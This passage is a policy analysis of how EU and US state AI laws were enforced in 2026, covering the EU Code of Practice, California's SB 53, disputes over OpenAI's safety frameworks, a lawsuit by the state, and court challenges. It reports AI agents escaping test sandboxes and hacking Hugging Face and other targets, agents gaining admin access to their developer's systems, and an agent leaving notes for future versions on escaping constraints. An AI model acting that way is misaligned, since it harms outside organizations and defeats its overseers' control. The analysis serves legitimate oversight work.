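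A developer can remove commercially sensitive information from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. California requires a large developer to publish the full framework with redactions, so people may learn more about a European developer's framework from what it publishes there. Publishing summaries makes sense for information that could help an attacker, but it gives researchers, journalists and competitors less to compare. Comparison with peers was the best-supported explanation for why companies cut their emissions after reporting became mandatory. The Code relies less on such comparison and more on the AI Office to read the documents and act on them.

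### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Many of them probably have no model with systemic risk, so for now the safety chapter matters to only a few.

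xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In a post on X in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow frontier model development in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on those models. The complaint about scope has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention forecasts or random samples of test results. But Meta can propose other ways to meet the Act's duties, and signing the Code removes much of the uncertainty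 about what the Commission will accept. The US administration also objected and, according to Bertuzzi, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list, but the Act applies to any general-purpose model they put on the EU market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or make the developer withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkmoor, which has revenue of $600 million, 3% would be $18 million, while California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

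The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

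The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

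The Commission soon became more openly critical, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a possible recall over specific incidents.

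Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office asked how the companies contain and test their models. It also asked for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

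On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

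### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were running internal tests when their agents escaped, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, which makes it hard to apply to an unreleased model.

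The Code supports the Commission's view more clearly than the Act does. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognize that they should assess and reduce risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But the Commission can fine a developer only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to work that the Act excludes.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company's servers is operating in the real world. This may help the Commission, but the Act defines such testing as a trial that someone sets up outside the laboratory, and neither company seems to have planned for its agents to leave the test environment.

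The Commission could instead argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risk properly. People familiar with the matter raised this possibility with Bloomberg. The argument would be strongest if the escaped agents ran on a model already available in the EU, or a version of one, because the duties to assess and secure that model would already apply.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its toughest powers are poorly suited to this problem. It cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company uses. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. A company can challenge any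 fine from the Commission before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

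## Do the new AI laws catch broken commitments and serious incidents?

Of the three state AI laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026, and it has caught little so far. A nonprofit accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with four model releases, but the state does not appear to have brought a case over any of them. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and state officials reportedly concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Four months later, California sued OpenAI over the break-in under general laws that predate AI.

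### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so it matters which document counts. OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, is the company's own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. It is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

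The newer document covers the four risks the Code requires. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each risk except harmful manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, a Tier 1 model is little more useful than a search engine. A Tier 2 model could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation because it considers its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

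| | Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on severe risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU's Code |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act covers |
| Main risks | Biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
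| Risk levels | "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 1 to 3, except for harmful manipulation |
| Release of a very dangerous model | OpenAI may consider it if a rival has released something similar | Only after OpenAI reduces the risk to an acceptable level |

The compliance document is stricter in one respect, because it makes no exception for a rival's release. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the document does not tie specific safeguards to each tier. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures that suit the model's capabilities. It says it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" consult outside experts. An official could check whether OpenAI had assessed a model at all, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards were too weak.

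OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might not violate OpenAI's duty to comply under SB 53, because the company has named a separate document as its legal framework. A prosecutor could argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also apply. Either argument would be harder to make than a simple claim that OpenAI broke its legal framework.

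Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with safety policies of their own, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If a developer uses one document as both its own safety policy and its legal compliance document, the whole policy becomes enforceable, which gives the developer a reason to write it cautiously. A company with two documents can make more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, but the state will have more trouble enforcing them.

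### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, before it had published the compliance document. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the riskiest cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals and withheld the full access that would have let customers automate the model at scale.

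Those restrictions guard against people who misuse a model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' commitments, said the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

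OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think the wording was ambiguous.

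OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable as policy, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed the model had reached the hacking threshold when it was unsure, but concluded that the model fell short of the autonomy threshold, and left out the extra safeguards, even though it lacked a definitive test.

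It is also a problem for SB 53 if a developer can use the release documents for the model in question to settle what a disputed promise means. OpenAI presented its explanation as a clarification, which would not trigger the law's duty to publish and justify changes to a framework. A court could reject that description, but only if the Attorney General brought a case. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

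The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the release as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group exists to look for violations, so it is not neutral. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little, basically that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

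### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, this time of the compliance document. The allegations concerned a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published no risk tier for any of them in any of the four categories.

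OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with particular regulations.

That answer works better for some of the risks than for others:

- **Harmful manipulation.** The compliance document has no tiers for this risk, so OpenAI had none to publish.
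- **Cyberattacks.** OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, meaning that it could carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Tier 3 describes much the same ability. Leaving out the tier looks like a technical fault, because readers still learned how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The Preparedness Framework covers biology too, so OpenAI could make a similar argument here.
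- **Loss of control.** According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk. It does cover AI self-improvement, which the compliance document treats as one source of loss of control, but a model can also deceive its developer or evade monitoring without improving itself.

The allegation about loss of control is the most serious. OpenAI states in the compliance document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and documents the results in what SB 53 calls a transparency report. SB 53 requires that report to summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess it, it seems to have broken its framework.

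OpenAI has possible defenses. It called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and it never explicitly promised to publish a tier for each model. It might argue that other tests in its system cards cover the same ground. It could also show that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and so fell outside SB 53, though it did not claim this in the replies Forlini reported.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious Attorney General. In both OpenAI disputes, a nonprofit raised the alarm after comparing the company's published promises with its published reports. Such comparisons can reveal that a developer left something out of a report, but usually not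 that it ran a test badly or ignored the result. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are more likely to catch those failures.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and placed the models in an isolated environment. The models got out and, apparently to find the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

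Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The discovery date could matter under SB 53, which gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it.

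But SB 53 probably did not require a report at all. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use. Three of its four categories require actual harm, so they clearly do not apply:

| Category in SB 53 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that leads to death or injury | Does not qualify: nobody was hurt, and the models were looking for test answers |
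| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Does not qualify: no deaths or injuries, and limited financial damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Does not qualify: OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The deception category has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

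A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

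The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this as excluding the break-in, since OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time. Arnold and Llerena's interpretation fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on a set task, not to find out whether the models would deceive the company or attack a real business.

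Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and the break-in was far from causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena may be a little too strict, because the condition concerns risk, not actual harm. When models escape a test and attack a company that nobody told them to attack, that is some evidence of how hard it will be to control more capable ones.

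In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter from 15 states that cited press reports of earlier warning signs at OpenAI. In one case, an AI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Evidence like this would strengthen the case that OpenAI's models used deception. But a developer may find such evidence only through a long investigation, and under SB 53 it can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether the model used deception. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because the purpose of a report is to start producing that information.

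California officials took the narrower view and said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did, and those did not trigger the law either, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

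The public might not have learned much from a mandatory report. The state does not have to publish these reports, and Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI voluntarily revealed more than that. The larger problem is that the state has no reliable way to learn about escapes that developers don't disclose. KQED observed that nobody in government knew how often companies had kept such incidents quiet.

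### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The 15 attorneys general relied on other laws instead, telling OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop running such tests until it showed that it could run them safely.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). At about the same time, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that the office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission had reportedly begun its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

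On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and misled customers and the public about how carefully it monitored its experiments. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked other targets too, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

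According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned this during its investigation, after one of those incidents had become public. Some of the others may have been minor, so we can't tell from the number alone how many a better reporting law should cover. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

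The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, which sounds very close to a violation of SB 53. But the title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, a broad category of conduct that harms the community. Violations of SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

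Bonta may have had practical reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while this lawsuit also seeks a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky activities (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A claim under SB 53 would also have had to overcome the vagueness of OpenAI's compliance document, which lists isolated test environments, limits on outgoing connections and continuous monitoring among its security measures. OpenAI could reply that it had all of these in July and that they failed. The state would then have to show that OpenAI had not really carried them out, for instance because nobody acted on the earlier warning signs.

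OpenAI said, in a statement Barmann quotes, that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem all the leading developers had found, and that it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. This complaint has some merit. Arnold and Llerena had warned that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that disclose more will attract more scrutiny. A company that sees OpenAI in court might reasonably decide to say less about its own incidents, unless the law requires it to report them. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

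### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once lobbied against. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents and have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

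Constantin quotes a narrow definition of those incidents that OpenAI proposed. A model's conduct would count only if it could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would count. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. That would not count because no third party was involved, even though a model that can take over its developer's systems may be harder to monitor or shut down.

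Some observers suspected OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also benefit from hindering competitors. OpenAI had already paid for stronger controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If the law required similar controls, its rivals would have to pay for them too. Asking for regulation could also make OpenAI look more responsible to regulators and investors after the break-in.

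Those motives are plausible, but they are not a good reason to reject the proposal. If the controls are worth having, competitors should probably have them too. Unless lawmakers also lowered SB 53's computing threshold, the new duties would apply to developers of the largest models and not to most small startups.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047. That bill required safeguards before training began, so it might have given the state something to enforce before the models escaped, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the break-in.

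Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues against expanding the law. The foundation thinks disclosure and incident reports leave developers room to experiment and let lawmakers write rules for demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a better argument against technical mandates than against wider reporting. A model that breaks into another company's systems is a demonstrated risk, and lawmakers need to hear about such incidents to follow the foundation's approach.

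Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was harmed. Developers would also report events that reveal unexpected abilities in dangerous fields or serious security failures. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice while it dealt with an incident and a fuller report afterward, and could include less urgent incidents in periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to investigate and to update the rules, because an event that is surprising today may be routine in two years.

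Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for the risk assessments that trigger reporting duties. Without them, a company that looks harder for problems has more to report, which gives companies a reason to look less. California's confidential summaries of internal risk have this weakness. They also recommend that states share important findings with the federal government and close allies, though some state laws restrict such sharing.

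*Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November with contributors from GovAI and elsewhere, gives the most detailed advice on how to carry out SB 53. It discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incoming incident reports. The OpenAI disputes make the question of detail urgent, because a more detailed framework would have left less room to argue about long-range autonomy or missing tiers. Sorting will matter more if lawmakers broaden the definition of an incident. If one company can lose control of its agents 80 times, the Office of Emergency Services could receive hundreds of reports a year and would have to find the few that need a quick response.

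The report also says California still needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and ensure that developers give the government enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which may help the state put the advice into practice. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates.

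Newsom announced further steps toward mandatory safety standards two days after California sued OpenAI. New York may be able to act sooner on incidents, because its new AI office will not need legislation to add reporting requirements.

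## Could the courts or Congress undo the state AI reporting laws?

Both could, but neither has so far. SB 53's requirement to publish catastrophic risk assessments is the part of that law courts are most likely to strike down, because it resembles the climate risk reporting that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November 2026. Congress could override all three state laws at once. A bipartisan draft bill would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, but no such bill appears to have passed by early December.

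Nobody appears to have sued directly over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The nearest case is xAI's challenge to a different California law that covers training data.

### SB 53 and the First Amendment

The Ninth Circuit let California require Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures because they are facts about a company's own operations, and blocked SB 261 because it requires contested judgments. No court has applied that distinction to SB 53, so the groupings in this table are inferences, not the published view of any court or lawyer.

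| SB 53 duty | Closer to | Best argument for the state | Best argument for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about a model | Scopes 1 and 2 | They describe a product that the developer is offering to customers | Only advertising and sales offers count as commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applies |
| Incident reports | Mostly Scopes 1 and 2 | They describe events that have already happened | Customers never see them, and some require a judgment about catastrophic risk |
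| Safety framework | Between the two | It describes the company's own rules and thresholds | The state chooses the subjects, including dangers the company may not believe in |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | SB 261 | They summarize the company's own work on its own product | They predict disasters that have never happened, on a subject that divides experts |

The facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, should be the easiest to defend. Before the climate ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, advised legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to a product, and not make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Facts about a model seem to meet all three conditions.

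Incident reports are a slightly harder case. A developer that reports an injury caused by someone altering its model's weights is describing an event, but before reporting that a model deceived it, the developer must decide whether the deception showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are also confidential, so customers can't use them to compare products, which weakens the claim that they are commercial speech. California could reply that the reports are ordinary regulatory filings, like a factory's accident reports.

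Both sides could cite the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) in a dispute over safety frameworks. The court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the judges also suggested a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and its existing content policies.

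California could argue that a safety framework is an existing policy of this kind. That argument should work well against Anthropic or OpenAI, which published frameworks years before the law required them. It would work less well against a new developer that has no framework and considers catastrophic risk far-fetched, because SB 53 requires that company to write a policy on the subject.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. This makes the law hard to enforce but should make it easier to defend in court, because a framework expresses the company's view of the danger rather than the state's. A developer can explain why it doubts that its model could help anyone make a biological weapon. The duty to follow the framework also mostly regulates conduct, which the First Amendment protects much less than speech. But if a court struck down the duty to write a framework, developers might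 have no framework to follow.

The risk assessments are the most open to legal challenge. The closest precedent may be a ruling on another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children and how they reduce them. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that the Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. SB 53 also calls for companies to assess and reduce risks from their products. California could argue that the children's law pushed companies to censor other people's speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer might reply that a model's answers are also speech.

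Scientific disagreement is another problem for California. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit allowed a city in 2019 to require notices about cell phone radiation despite disagreement about the danger. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so California probably couldn't rely on the lenient *Zauderer* standard for these assessments. One point in California's favor is that a developer can conclude in its assessment that a model is safe, whereas a warning label makes a company call its product dangerous.

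A court could also treat test results differently from the conclusions a developer draws from them. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses. That score is a fact about the product, much like an emissions figure, while the claim that the model poses a low risk of catastrophe is a prediction. A law that required developers to disclose the results of specified tests would therefore be safer under the climate ruling, and readers could compare developers more easily. But legislators or an agency would have to choose the tests and replace them as models improved.

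If strict scrutiny applied, California would have a strong purpose, preventing mass deaths. But a developer could propose voluntary reporting and direct regulation as less restrictive alternatives, as the court did in the climate case. Developers published risk assessments voluntarily before SB 53, which supports the case for voluntary reporting, although the dispute over OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessments suggests that voluntary reports leave gaps. Direct regulation would mean requiring particular tests or safeguards, as SB 1047 would have done, so a developer that defeated SB 53 in court might end up with a stricter law.

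### xAI's case against the training data law

California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022, with no exemption for small companies. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which the state has also used to sue OpenAI.

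xAI sued three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It makes three main claims:

- The law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. xAI also argues that concerns about political bias in AI partly motivated the law.
- The law takes the company's property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, by making it publish trade secrets.
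- The law is unconstitutionally vague, because it doesn't say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) doubts some of these arguments. AB 2013 doesn't require disclosures about bias, and OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries without apparent difficulty. He thinks the property claim has some support because the law covers models released before it existed, whose developers could have expected to keep the information secret. SB 53 is less exposed to that claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

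In early March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. xAI had the right to sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the company's trade secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

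On the First Amendment, Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He suggested they might be factual and uncontroversial, but still applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold note his warning that xAI could still have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

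xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Bernal has paused his own proceedings until it does, and the law remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

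The climate ruling came nine days before that hearing and probably helps California. The sources of a developer's training data are facts about its own operations, and customers may want to know them when choosing a model. xAI could compare its data to Scope 3 emissions because much of it came from other people, but a developer knows which datasets it used and wouldn't have to estimate.

The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* also supports the state. The institute, which specializes in free speech law, urged the court to uphold Bernal's ruling on the First Amendment claim. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?* goes further and says that courts have consistently rejected arguments like xAI's. That claim is too confident, given the Ninth Circuit's rulings on social media reports and SB 261.

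The effect on SB 53 depends on which test the court chooses. If it applied strict scrutiny to the required disclosure of plain facts about training data, almost every AI disclosure law in its jurisdiction would be in danger. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue than the more lenient standard California wants. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told Transformer that such lawsuits have significant costs and that laws could be paused and restarted unpredictably while courts consider the cases.

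Rashkovich nevertheless expects the courts to favor California, and a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". Both of their groups back the state in the case. A loss for California would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, though judges there could find the reasoning persuasive.

SB 53 may not reach a court soon. Anthropic supported the law, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it, so neither seems likely to challenge it. If California accused a developer of violating SB 53, the developer could raise a First Amendment defense. California avoided that risk in its case against OpenAI by suing under older laws.

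### What Washington has done so far

Federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law where the two conflict or where Congress reserves a subject for itself. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the Justice Department has an AI Litigation Task Force to do this.

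Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes how the federal government might use the order against New York's law. The government could argue that the disclosures are compelled speech, or that the state is effectively deciding how developers manage their models everywhere. The climate ruling strengthens the first argument, at least for risk assessments. The second looks weaker, because the district judge in the climate case dismissed a similar claim. The firm also thinks the federal government might withhold funding from states that keep or enforce their AI laws.

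So far the Justice Department appears to have concentrated on AI laws other than the reporting laws. By early May 2026 it had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 07 2026* (2026). That act banned "algorithmic discrimination", AI output that could lead to decisions disfavoring people. Colorado had repealed the act by the time a new federal proposal aimed at state AI laws singled it out in July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

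In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without joining the case.

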